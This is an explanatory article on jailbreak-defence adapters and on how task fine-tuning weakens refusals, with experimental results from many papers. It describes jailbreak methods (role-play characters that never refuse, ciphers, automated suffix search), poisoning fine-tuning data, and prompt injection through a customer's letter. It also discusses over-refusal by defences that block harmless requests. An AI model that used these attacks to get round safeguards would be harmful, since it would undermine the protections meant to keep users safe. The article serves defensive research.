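# Fine-tuning jailbreak-defence adapters together with task data

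## What is a defensive adapter, and why train it with task data?

A defensive adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a language model so that it refuses harmful requests, including disguised ones. Suppose an insurance company downloads an open-weight model with eight billion parameters to summarise customers' letters. The model's developer has already trained it to refuse requests for, say, a phishing email, but the company expects some users to disguise such requests, so it adds a defensive adapter. It then trains the model on several thousand letters and the summaries its staff wrote. The model's summaries improve, but it is unclear whether the defence still works.

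### Fine-tuning, adapters and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. For summarisation, each example is a document paired with its summary. The training algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each word of the reference summary, given the document and the words before it. Full fine-tuning changes all of the weights, so every task produces a complete new copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *LoRA* that one copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, takes up 350 GB, so copies for a hundred tasks would fill 35 TB.

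An adapter is a small set of weights trained while the model's original weights stay frozen. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for such methods, names parameter efficiency (the trained part is small) and modularity (it can be attached or removed) as their defining properties. The early design in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) puts narrow extra layers inside the network, which slow the model because it has to run them in sequence with its existing layers. Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of roughly 20 to 30 per cent in GPT-2 medium when it handled one short input at a time.

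Their own method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, avoids the delay. A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output Wx. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns and the rank is 8, then A has 8 rows and 4096 columns, and B has 4096 rows and 8 columns. A maps the 4096 numbers of the input to 8, and B maps those 8 back to 4096. The update can therefore change the output along at most eight directions, however long the training lasts. The number of trainable weights is the rank times the sum of the two dimensions, 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, which is about 0.4% of the 16,777,216 weights in W. These are ordinary settings, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same figures to illustrate the method.

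Two details of LoRA matter for safety. First, B starts at zero, so before the first training step the model behaves exactly as it did without the adapter, and any later change in its refusals comes from the training. Second, BA has the same shape as W, so a developer can add it to W without slowing the model, subtract it later, or replace it with another product. Hu and colleagues intended this for switching between tasks, but it also lets a developer add or remove a defence.

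### A defence in the form of an adapter

Developers usually train a defensive adapter on general safety data, which is not collected for any particular task. The data pairs harmful requests with safe answers, and often includes harmless requests so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

A developer could instead train the whole model to be safer, or run a second model that screens inputs and outputs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak defences, notes that defences based on fine-tuning build safety into the weights and add very little overhead per request, while many others need several passes or an auxiliary model. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that a separate module is easier to maintain, because when safety and task skill share parameters, a newly discovered attack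 means retraining and redeploying the whole model. Safety training can also reduce ordinary performance, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax.

Krishna and colleagues at Apple built their module as a small network that runs beside the base model, rather than as a LoRA. It takes in the base model's internal activations and produces its own scores for the next word. The final scores are a blend, λz + (1 − λ)s, where z is the base model's scores and s is the module's. An operator strengthens the defence by lowering λ.

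In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) use LoRA with unusual training data. They train one rank-4 adapter on about 18,000 synthetic documents in which an AI assistant, or an AI character in a story, follows a written set of principles. They train another on a matching corpus that they generated from a handbook on careful work, with no ethical content. They then subtract the handbook adapter from the principles adapter, which is meant to cancel what the two have in common, such as register and format. They apply the remaining weight change, ΔW, as W + αΔW, where α sets the strength. The method differs from the usual one because the adapters never train on harmful requests or jailbreaks, but the result serves the same purpose.

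### Three threats that papers often mix

The simplest threat is a harmful request made without hiding the intent. *Unified Defense for Large Language Models against Jailbreak and Fine-Tuning Attacks* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025), which is about models for education, gives the example "Write an answer key for students to cheat on an exam".

A jailbreak is an input written or optimised to make a model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as applying a transformation τ to a harmful prompt P to get a new prompt τ(P). The transformation might append an instruction to open the answer with an agreeable phrase, or rewrite the request in Base64, a standard encoding of text as letters and digits. If τ leaves P unchanged, τ(P) is the plain request.

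NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts manual jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. Some set the model's training goals against each other, for instance by telling it to play a character who never refuses. Others put the request in a form that the model can understand but that its safety training did not include, such as a cipher or a less common language. Attackers also automate jailbreaks, either by searching for strings of characters that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, or by having another language model rewrite the request over several turns. All of these attacks change only the input, not the target model's weights.

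Harmful examples in the fine-tuning data do change the weights. A contractor who prepares the insurer's training set could slip in a few dozen harmful requests with compliant answers. After training, harmful requests no longer need to be disguised. Yi and colleagues define success as a much higher probability of a harmful answer to the original, unmodified request. Such data can also get in by accident. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes experiments in which an attacker fine-tunes a model on 5 to 100 harmful pairs. However, it presents its mixed-adapter case, where task performance also matters, as a test against accidental contamination, not against an attacker who chooses the harmful share.

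Researchers disagree on whether fine-tuning attacks are jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) covers fine-tuning on malicious data as a kind of jailbreak attack, while *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) treats jailbreaks as a different scenario. Researchers also define fine-tuning attacks differently, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. Some mean a hidden trigger that the attacker plants in the model, while others mean any loss of safe behaviour after further training.

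Testing with plain harmful requests is a reasonable way to check for poisoned training data, because the damage shows even when the requests aren't disguised, but we learn little about jailbreaks from it. Much of the published evidence on adapters and task training comes from such tests, so when a paper claims robustness, it is worth checking which prompts the researchers used.

Because the insurer's model processes outside documents, a customer could also write instructions into a letter in the hope that the summariser will follow them. NIST classes this as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker is not the system's main user but controls a document that the model takes in. A defence against jailbreaks does not necessarily prevent it.

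### What the experiments measure

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that get an answer a judge classifies as harmful, so a lower ASR is safer. If the judge classifies 30 of 200 answers as harmful, the ASR is 15%.

The judge may be a person, a simple keyword match or another language model, and its threshold affects the result. Lowet and Kurzeja, for example, have Claude Haiku 4.5 grade each answer with a published rubric and count only scores above 0.5, so that a vague or unconvincing answer does not count as a success. The number of attempts also matters. Suppose each attempt independently has a 10% chance of working. With one attempt per request, the ASR is 10%. With ten attempts, where one success is enough, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Both are valid ASRs for the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore say that such rates should be compared only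 if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. The ASR also depends on whether the prompts come from a fixed list (a static test) or from a search against the particular model (an adaptive attack).

Utility is performance on harmless work. If reviewers accept 88 of 100 summaries of letters that were not in the training set, task utility is 88%. Researchers often test general ability too, since a model may summarise well but have become worse at other tasks. Lowet and Kurzeja test knowledge, mathematics, coding and the use of software tools.

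Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request because it looks harmful, as when the insurer's model declines to summarise a customer's letter about a burglary. It needs a separate test because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, and a set of bland task examples may contain nothing that would trigger a mistaken refusal. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) likewise warns that the accuracy of small prompt-screening classifiers on data like their training data does not show how often they flag innocent prompts. Tests for over-refusal therefore use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

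### Two sets of weight changes, one model

Suppose the insurer's defensive adapter learned from short, direct questions, but the task is to summarise letters of two or three pages. A harmful request can take the same form. A user might paste in a long, rambling text about making a weapon and ask for a summary in numbered steps. Nothing in the safety data looked like this, so it is hard to predict whether the adapter will produce a refusal. A harmful request written in cipher also looks unlike the safety data, but here the task's ordinary format disguises the request.

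The weights raise a separate problem. If the insurer keeps the defence (s) and the task (t) in two LoRA adapters on the same matrix, the model computes with

W′ = W + BₛAₛ + BₜAₜ

Every input passes through both changes, so the task term also acts on harmful requests. Placing the adapters on different matrices does not fully separate them, because later layers work on the output of earlier ones. If the insurer instead keeps training the defensive adapter on letters, the task examples alter the defence directly. Even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken safe behaviour. Li and colleagues prefer the word "drift" for such changes, partly because a model can also drift towards refusing too much.

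If the defence is trained with task data, the safety examples can take the form of the task, and the weights can be optimised for both purposes. The simplest version minimises the task error plus μ times the safety error, where μ sets how much a safety mistake counts.

Training a defensive adapter with task data gives up some of the modularity that makes adapters attractive. One team can train a general defence once and let many users attach it. A defence trained with insurance letters may not help a firm that writes code, and each new task may need another training run. Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how poorly the general defence handles the task's requests and how much of that defence remains after task training.

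Defensive adapters fall into three groups according to what happens to their own weights while the model learns the task. For adapters, this grouping is more useful than the one surveys commonly use, which sorts defences by whether they are applied before, during or after fine-tuning.

- Train both together. In joint fine-tuning, one run updates the adapter weights on safety examples and task examples. The firm needs safety data at hand when it trains for the task, and it has to choose the mix.
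- Protect the defence while the model learns the task. The firm might freeze the defensive adapter, or keep task updates away from the directions in weight space that seem to carry safe behaviour. Keeping updates away from such directions requires some way of finding them.
- Add the defence afterwards and adjust it. The firm trains for the task first, then attaches a ready-made defensive adapter and sets its strength, much as α does in the formula above. This suits someone who holds only a finished task model, but the adapter then has to work on weights other than those it was trained with.

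## What does a defence trained on general data cost by itself?

A defensive adapter may make the insurer's model worse at ordinary work even before the model is trained on any letters. The model may refuse harmless requests and give worse answers to the requests it accepts. If the insurer doesn't measure this loss before task training, it may later blame the training for damage that the defence caused.

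*SoK* compares sixteen jailbreak defences, few of them adapters, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful prompts. Without a defence, the model refused 8% of the harmless prompts and complied with 2.5% of the harmful ones. Five defences reduced compliance with harmful prompts to zero. Of these, the one that refused the fewest harmless prompts still refused 17.6% of them, and two refused everything. Refusing everything gives an accuracy of 44.4%, because refusal is the right answer to 200 of the 450 prompts. Four defences made the model refuse fewer harmless prompts than it did without a defence, but it still complied with 2% to 4.5% of the harmful ones, about the same as before.

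A defence can also lower the quality of answers. Aligner, which uses a second model to rewrite the first one's answers, reduced a combined utility score on the harmless prompts from 76.0% to 44.8%. The harmful prompts in XSTest are not disguised, and the undefended model already refused nearly all of them, so these figures are better evidence of how much a defence reduces usefulness than of how well it protects against jailbreaks.

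### Refusal training with LoRA

The simplest defensive adapter is a LoRA that acts on every input in the same way. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked whether such an adapter needs general data alongside the safety data to keep the model useful. Their safety data was 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers. They trained three instruction-tuned models in three ways: full fine-tuning on the safety data, full fine-tuning on the safety data plus 12,000 general instructions, and LoRA on the safety data alone.

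They tested the resulting models on three fixed sets of harmful prompts and on several tests of ability. The table gives the ASR on WildJailbreak, the set on which most of the trained models did worst. MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10, MMLU uses multiple-choice exam questions, and MATH-500 uses competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Training | ASR (%) | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
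|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| | Full, safety only | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| | Full, mixed | 16.25 | 6.80 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| | LoRA, safety only | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| | Full, safety only | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| | Full, mixed | 15.30 | 7.10 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| | LoRA, safety only | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
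| Mistral-7B | None | 56.70 | 6.55 | 56.81 | 10.0 |
| | Full, safety only | 0.00 | 3.08 | 6.25 | 0.4 |
| | Full, mixed | 29.35 | 5.83 | 55.50 | 14.4 |
| | LoRA, safety only | 7.15 | 6.20 | 53.36 | 12.6 |

Full fine-tuning on safety data alone stopped almost every attack but severely reduced the general ability of Llama and Mistral. Llama scored 9.34% on MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and Mou and colleagues found frequent refusals of harmless instructions when they read the outputs. Adding general data restored most of the lost ability in those two models, but many of the jailbreaks worked again. LoRA fine-tuning on the same 4,000 safety examples kept most of the protection and nearly all of the ability.

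Mistral lost about 3.5 points on MMLU and some conversational quality. The MMLU scores need some caution, because Llama gained nine points from training on 12,000 general instructions, which probably taught it more about how to format an answer than about the exam subjects. The comparison also does not report over-refusal, the loss one would most expect from an adapter trained only on harmful requests.

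Small losses may also add up over repeated updates. In a second experiment, Mou and colleagues split the fifteen jailbreak types in their training data into three groups and added them in successive rounds, as a developer might when new attacks appear. Llama's attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 18.30% to 1.50%, while its MT-Bench score fell from 7.43 to 7.39, 7.22 and then 7.16.

### Is the safety update orthogonal to everything else?

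Mou and colleagues explain LoRA's low cost by geometry. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies each input direction. They take the eight strongest input directions of the original matrix W (the columns of V₀) and the eight strongest of the update ΔW (the columns of V_Δ), and compute

V_Δᵀ V₀

This is an 8 × 8 table of cosines. If every entry is near zero, the update responds to inputs that W does not amplify strongly, so it should not interfere with W's main function. The largest entry was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and generally above 0.4 with full fine-tuning.

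The result is weaker than the word "orthogonal" suggests. A matrix with 4,096 input directions uses far more than eight of them, and if it has full rank, no update can be orthogonal to them all. Small cosines also arise by chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and the largest of 64 such cosines will be around 0.04. A similarity below 0.1 is therefore not far from what an update unrelated to W would show, whether or not the update was related to safety.

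Two of their other measurements are more persuasive. They fed harmless and jailbreak prompts through the models and recorded how far the internal activations moved at each layer. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA moved them less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, even though its weight changes were larger in most layers. They also trained LoRA adapters on 4,000 samples each of finance and coding data. Both adapters reduced Llama's general ability more than the safety adapter did, and both were more similar to the original matrix. So the safety update seems to interfere less than an ordinary task update, though researchers dispute whether safe behaviour has directions of its own that later training could avoid.

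### The safety tax, and where LoRA stops helping

Safety training can considerably weaken the performance of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned such models to refuse harmful requests, which made the models safer but worse at reasoning. They called this loss the safety tax.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the procedure with LoRA on three models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on harmful requests paired with refusals, then tested them on mathematics, science and coding. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to the original level, with slight drops in a few cases, such as the largest model on coding. A rank-1 adapter was enough. Mou and colleagues, however,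 found that very small ranks reduced ability somewhat more than larger ones, so the best rank seems to depend on the model and the data.

To explain the result, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse a simplified linear model. The old ability depends on one set of input directions, and the new task depends on another set perpendicular to the first. The new task's data also contains a little noise along the old directions. This noise is irrelevant to the correct answers, so the best fit to the new data sets the weights on the old directions to zero. Full fine-tuning reaches that fit and so erases the old ability.

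LoRA can change only r directions. It spends them first on the new task, where the error is largest, and only the surplus goes to erasing the old ability. If the surplus is Δ, then, apart from a negligible term,

loss of old ability ≤ C × Δ / d

Here C is the error of a model that has lost the ability entirely, and d is the ability's intrinsic dimension, which is high when the ability uses many directions about equally. With a surplus of one, the upper bound on the loss is 83% of C when d = 1.2 and less than 1% when d = 118.5. LoRA should therefore work best when safety needs few directions and the ability being protected uses many.

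Xue and Mirzasoleiman then tried Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model that does not specialise in reasoning, and measured utility with three language-understanding tests. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. They suggest this is because following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning and so has a lower intrinsic dimension, but they offer this as a plausible explanation, not a measured result.

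This seems to contradict Mou and colleagues, whose three models also follow instructions rather than specialise in reasoning. The difference may come from model size, since their models have about five times as many parameters, or from the choice of tests. The insurer's eight-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model is closer to theirs, so the insurer can reasonably expect a small loss, but it would have to check summarisation itself.

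The safety tests also differed. Mou and colleagues tested jailbreaks, while Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested harmful requests and excluded jailbreaks, saying that these usually require defences beyond safety fine-tuning.

### A defence that depends on the prompt

A LoRA that is always on makes the same change to the weights whether the user wants a summary or a bomb recipe. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, leave the weights alone and add something to the prompt instead. Earlier defences of this type add a fixed text or a fixed set of numbers to every prompt. Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization (DDPO) computes a new addition for each one, inside the model:

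1. Obidov and colleagues first run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and compare the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each prompt. They pick the layer where the two groups are least alike. In their five models it typically lay between 62% and 81% of the way through the network.
2. When a new prompt arrives, the model processes it up to that layer, with one empty position that the other tokens ignore.
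3. A small two-layer network takes the activation at the prompt's last token and turns it into a single vector, the defensive embedding.
4. This vector fills the empty position. From the next layer on, the model treats it as one more token in its context, and it keeps the same vector for the whole answer.

Only the small network learns. Its training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

L = λₕLₕ + λ_bL_b

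Lₕ measures how far the model is from giving a standard refusal to a harmful prompt, and L_b how far it is from giving a helpful answer to a harmless one. The weights λₕ and λ_b set how much each kind of mistake counts. The second term penalises the network for interfering with harmless prompts, which training only on refusals does not do.

The training data included 50 jailbreak prompts, some written by people and some produced by GCG, an automated string search guided by the model's gradients. The researchers tested eight kinds of jailbreak and the plain harmful request, with 230 unseen examples of each. The table also gives the share of 500 hard harmless prompts that the model answered properly. In one such prompt, a student who "bombed" a test wants help with an apology.

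| Model | Average ASR (%), without → with DDPO | Hard harmless prompts answered (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.77 → 0.77 | 94.45 → 97.80 | 65.46 → 63.53 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59.52 → 0.39 | 91.45 → 94.60 | 47.07 → 46.44 |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.39 → 0.68 | 90.91 → 95.80 | 54.70 → 53.85 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.63 → 1.40 | 69.36 → 93.20 | 50.21 → 50.07 |
| OpenChat-7B | 71.20 → 0.97 | 96.45 → 95.60 | 60.75 → 60.90 |

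On these tests, the defence lowered MMLU scores by at most two points, and four of the five models answered more of the hard harmless prompts than before. An older method, RPO, which adds a fixed suffix to every prompt, also reduced Vicuna's ASR to 2.95%. But with RPO the model answered only 11.80% of the hard harmless prompts and scored 26.00% on MMLU, about the same as guessing.

To find out what made the difference, Obidov and colleagues trained a fixed vector on the same data and injected it at the same layer. This reduced the ASR on DeepSeek from 59.52% to 22.90%, whereas DDPO reduced it to 0.39%. The fixed vector changed almost nothing on Llama-2 and raised the ASR on the other three models, for example to 47.20% on Vicuna. Most of DDPO's benefit therefore comes from computing the vector for each prompt.

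It is safer to read the attack figures as a static test, because Obidov and colleagues describe a test on unseen prompts and nowhere state that they optimised the attacks against the defended model. The attacker they assume knows the model's weights and could run GCG against the model with the module attached, since gradients also pass through the small network. On Llama-3, plain requests got harmful answers slightly more often with the module (2.61%) than without it (1.29%), though the difference is only a few prompts.

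### Acting only on suspicious prompts

DDPO adds a vector to every prompt and relies on training to keep that vector from doing harm on benign prompts. The alternative is a separate detector that switches the defence on.

Suppose an always-on defence lowers the quality of the insurer's summaries by eight points. If a detector turns the defence on for only 5% of harmless letters, the average loss falls to 0.05 × 8, or 0.4 points. But the detector will miss some harmful requests. If it misses 10% of them, and the bare model answers 30% of harmful requests while the defended model answers 1%, the overall ASR is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1%, or 3.9%, nearly four times that of the always-on defence.

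Krishna and colleagues tried using their safety module, a side network, only on prompts classified as unsafe. They blend its scores for the next word with the base model's, and λ is the base model's weight in the blend. A second small module classifies the prompt. If it labels the prompt safe, λ is 1 and the answer comes from the base model alone. Otherwise, λ drops and the safety module takes over.

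The experiments used Zephyr-7B, a model without explicit safety training, and measured safety with StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing a model's answers to forbidden prompts are. An ordinary LoRA and the side network with the classifier both cut this score by 93%. The LoRA kept 90% of the base model's MT-Bench performance, while the side network kept 98% and added less than 2% to the computation.

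Some of the 93% reduction may reflect badly written answers rather than refusals. Without the classifier, the same side network achieved only a 45% reduction at its best setting, and its MT-Bench score dropped quickly as λ was lowered. The 93% result uses λ = 0 for flagged prompts, so the side network's scores alone determine those answers, and StrongREJECT rates any unhelpful answer low. Krishna and colleagues note this effect in an earlier version of the module. A muddled answer to a harmful request is acceptable, but a customer whose innocent letter triggers the classifier may get one too.

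They also built a larger module that copies the base model's last two layers and trains the copies. It writes much better, keeping 92% of the MT-Bench score even when it is always on. With the classifier, it reduced the StrongREJECT score by 83%, with no discernible loss on MT-Bench and less than 8% extra computation. The larger module looks like the better choice for the insurer, since false alarms would do less damage.

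*CLEAR* (2026) applies the same idea to LoRA. A gate computes a number g between 0 and 1 for each prompt, and the model uses

W′ = W + gΔW

The model is identical to the original when g is 0, and the safety adapter has its full effect when g is 1. The system first runs the prompt through the model with the adapter off. A small two-layer network then computes g from the activations at three intermediate and later layers, and g stays fixed for the whole answer.

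The gate and the adapter train together but on different examples. The gate trains on harmful and harmless prompts, both plain and disguised. The loss gives disguised prompts more weight because they are easier to confuse, and it also penalises any pair in which a harmful prompt does not outscore a harmless one by a set margin. The adapter trains only on harmful prompts with safe answers, so it does not have to learn to answer ordinary questions.

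On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gated defence cut the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used here without jailbreaks, from 32.25% to 0.50%. An always-on LoRA trained on the same data cut it to 0.00%, but lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 75.06% to 66.72%. With the gate, the GSM8K score was 73.46%. Refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 2.8% to 4.8% with the gate and to 6.4% without it, counting only answers that open with a stock phrase such as "I cannot".

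The always-on LoRA in this experiment lowered the mathematics score by more than eight points, whereas Mou and colleagues saw almost no drop with theirs on a closely related model. The amount of training may explain the difference, since they used 4,000 examples and the training set in *CLEAR* has 261,559, about 65 times as many. The mathematics tests also differ, so this is a guess, but it would be unwise to assume that an adapter does little harm to performance just because it is a LoRA.

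### When the detector is wrong

When a gate opens on a harmless prompt, it brings back the side effects it is meant to prevent. The MMLU results in *CLEAR* suggest that this happens on some ordinary questions, because the score could not have changed if the gate had stayed at zero. Llama's score fell from 66.76% to 63.62% with the gate, slightly below the 64.18% with the always-on LoRA. Some MMLU subjects, such as virology and computer security, may resemble the harmful prompts in the gate's training data. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the gate raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 4.8% to 9.6%, compared with 4.4% for the always-on LoRA.

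The gate seems to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones better in larger models. Across Qwen2.5 models, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one rose from 78% at 0.5 billion parameters to 96% at 7 billion, and the largest model showed no drop on GSM8K or MMLU. The insurer's letters may still be harder to classify than the test prompts, because a claim about a stabbing or a house fire shares much of its vocabulary with a harmful request.

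A detector can also fail because it was trained for a different purpose. Prompt Guard, Meta's small classifier for injected instructions and jailbreaks, flagged nearly all of the XSTest prompts in *CLEAR* and labelled many of the harmless ones as injections. It is also one of the two defences that refused everything in *SoK*, quite possibly for the same reason.

Missed attacks are the more serious failure. If the gate gives a harmful request a score near zero, the adapter does almost nothing and the user gets whatever the base model would have written. The 3.9% in the insurer's example is optimistic because it holds only if the detector misses requests at random, whereas an attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets through.

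*CLEAR* includes one exploratory attack that adds small disturbances to Gemma's internal activations. The attack succeeded in 0% to 18.4% of cases on the gated model, depending on the layer, and in 31% to 54% on the always-on LoRA. But the gated model also used a second defence, which pulls activations towards those of harmless prompts, more strongly when the gate's score is high, so the comparison does not isolate the gate's effect. The experiment also did not include a search for prompts that fool the gate, although the prompt is all an ordinary user can change.

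### No test after task training

None of these experiments trains a defended model on a downstream task and then measures the defence again. Mou and colleagues trained finance and coding adapters, but only to compare them with the safety adapter, and did not report attaching a task adapter and the safety adapter to the same model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did safety training after reasoning training, so their results show how safety training affects an existing ability. Obidov and colleagues do not report retesting DDPO after task training. Krishna and colleagues report no such test either, and leave combinations with task-specific adapters to future work. *CLEAR* adds its gated adapter to a model that already had other safety training, which does not count as a downstream task here.

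This test is particularly useful for the modules that react to the prompt, because all three are trained on the activations of one frozen model. When the insurer trains that model on letters, the activations change, and a pattern that indicated a harmful request may now mean something else or no longer appear. An always-on LoRA has no detector that this could disrupt, but its weight change would be combined with weights that were absent during its refusal training. Developers who build modules for an already fine-tuned model face the same mismatch.

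## Why does task fine-tuning weaken a defence?

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary chat models, whose developers trained them to refuse harmful requests but added no separate defence. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They used the officially recommended settings for Llama. They then gave the models plain harmful requests from eleven categories and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5.

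After training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the top harm score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on Dolly raised the two rates to 23.9% and 12.1%. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others. Training on ten deliberately harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Harmless data does much less damage than poisoned data, but a firm has no obvious reason to check for that damage.

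### What later studies found

In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked three newer models over much longer training. The table shows the ASR on plain harmful requests as the models learned to solve mathematical word problems or to turn questions into database queries.

| Model | Task | Before (%) | 5 epochs (%) | 10 epochs (%) | 20 epochs (%) |
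|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 1.5 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| | Code | 1.5 | 28.5 | 36.4 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 23.6 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 42.0 |
| | Code | 23.6 | 34.5 | 41.3 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 12.1 | 14.5 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| | Code | 12.1 | 27.0 | 39.4 | 52.8 |

The code dataset has eight to ten times as many examples, so at the same batch size each epoch updates the weights eight to ten times as often. The comparison therefore doesn't show that code is the more dangerous subject. The figures are also less exact than they look, since the same paper elsewhere gives a different value, 21.8%, for Qwen after five epochs of code.

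Such results can vary widely by chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly with LoRA. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which determine the random elements of training. For both models and both datasets, fine-tuning substantially raised the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled. But after four epochs on Dolly, Llama's share could be 73% or 82%, depending on the seed. If the ASR is five points lower in a single run with a defence, the difference may be due to chance.

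Two details make the absolute numbers hard to interpret. Fraser and colleagues call both models instruction-tuned, but they link to pages named after the versions released before instruction tuning, so the models may have had little safety training to lose. The judge also counted some essentially harmless answers as fulfilled requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the choice of safety benchmark and judge.

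Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, found that the damage from harmless data was inconsistent across datasets and training settings, so they made 5% of their training data unsafe to get measurable damage. The insurer should therefore expect training on letters to weaken the defence somewhat, but it can't use someone else's experiment to tell how much.

### Refusals that depend on the opening words

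Each token depends on those before it, so an answer that opens with "I'm sorry" usually continues as a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure, here is" usually continues with help. According to the shallow alignment hypothesis, safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

Suppose the insurer's model opens with a refusal for 99% of harmful requests and gives harmful help in 80% of the remaining cases. Its ASR is 0.01 × 80%, or 0.8%. The summaries in the training data never open with an apology. If, after training on them, the model opens with a refusal for only 85% of harmful requests, the ASR rises to 0.15 × 80%, or 12%, even though the rate of harmful help in the remaining cases is still 80%.

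One experiment by Qi and colleagues fits this explanation. They wrote ten harmless conversations in which the model adopts the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and begins its answers with a fixed phrase of agreement. After five epochs of fine-tuning on these conversations, Llama-2's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 72.1%. However, the test prompts used the same identity, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the opening phrase from that of the role.

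Better evidence comes from DeepAlign, which extends refusal training deeper into the answer so that a model that has started to comply can still stop. Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested it as a comparison for their own method. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on code, Llama's ASR was 45.0% with no safety examples, 38.5% with ordinary safety examples mixed in, and 25.0% with DeepAlign. DeepAlign also had the lowest ASR of the four existing defences in every other comparison of this type. The opening tokens therefore seem to matter, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a quarter of harmful requests still succeeded.

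### Task updates that push against safety

Another explanation looks at the weight changes themselves. At each training step, the algorithm moves the weights by −ηgₜ, where gₜ is the gradient of the task error and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If gₛ is the gradient of the safety error, a small step changes that error by about

ΔLₛ ≈ −η(gₛ · gₜ)

When the dot product of the two gradients is negative, a training step that improves the summaries makes the refusals worse. Zhang, Ma and colleagues tracked the cosine between the two gradients while they trained Llama on mathematics and code. It fluctuated around zero and was often negative. The two goals conflict only at some steps, but small losses can build up over thousands of them.

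They then changed the training to test whether the conflict caused the erosion. Whenever the dot product was negative, they removed the part of the task gradient that lay along the main directions of the safety gradient. After five epochs of mathematics, Llama's ASR was 0.0%, compared with 7.6% after ordinary training, and its accuracy barely changed (84.7% compared with 84.9%). This is fairly strong evidence that the conflicting part of the update weakens the defence.

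The results for Mistral are harder to explain. With the same correction, its ASR fell from 23.6% to 1.8% after mathematics training. Removing a harmful part of an update should preserve safety, but not improve it this much. Zhang, Ma and colleagues point out that some task examples push the model towards safer behaviour, and their method keeps the updates from those examples. But the ASR would also fall if the model had become more likely to refuse all requests.

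### Forgetting without safety examples

Task fine-tuning may weaken a defence even when the task doesn't conflict with it. A network can lose an ability when training changes its weights for another purpose and includes no examples that would correct the loss. If refusals are lost this way, adding safety examples to the task data should help.

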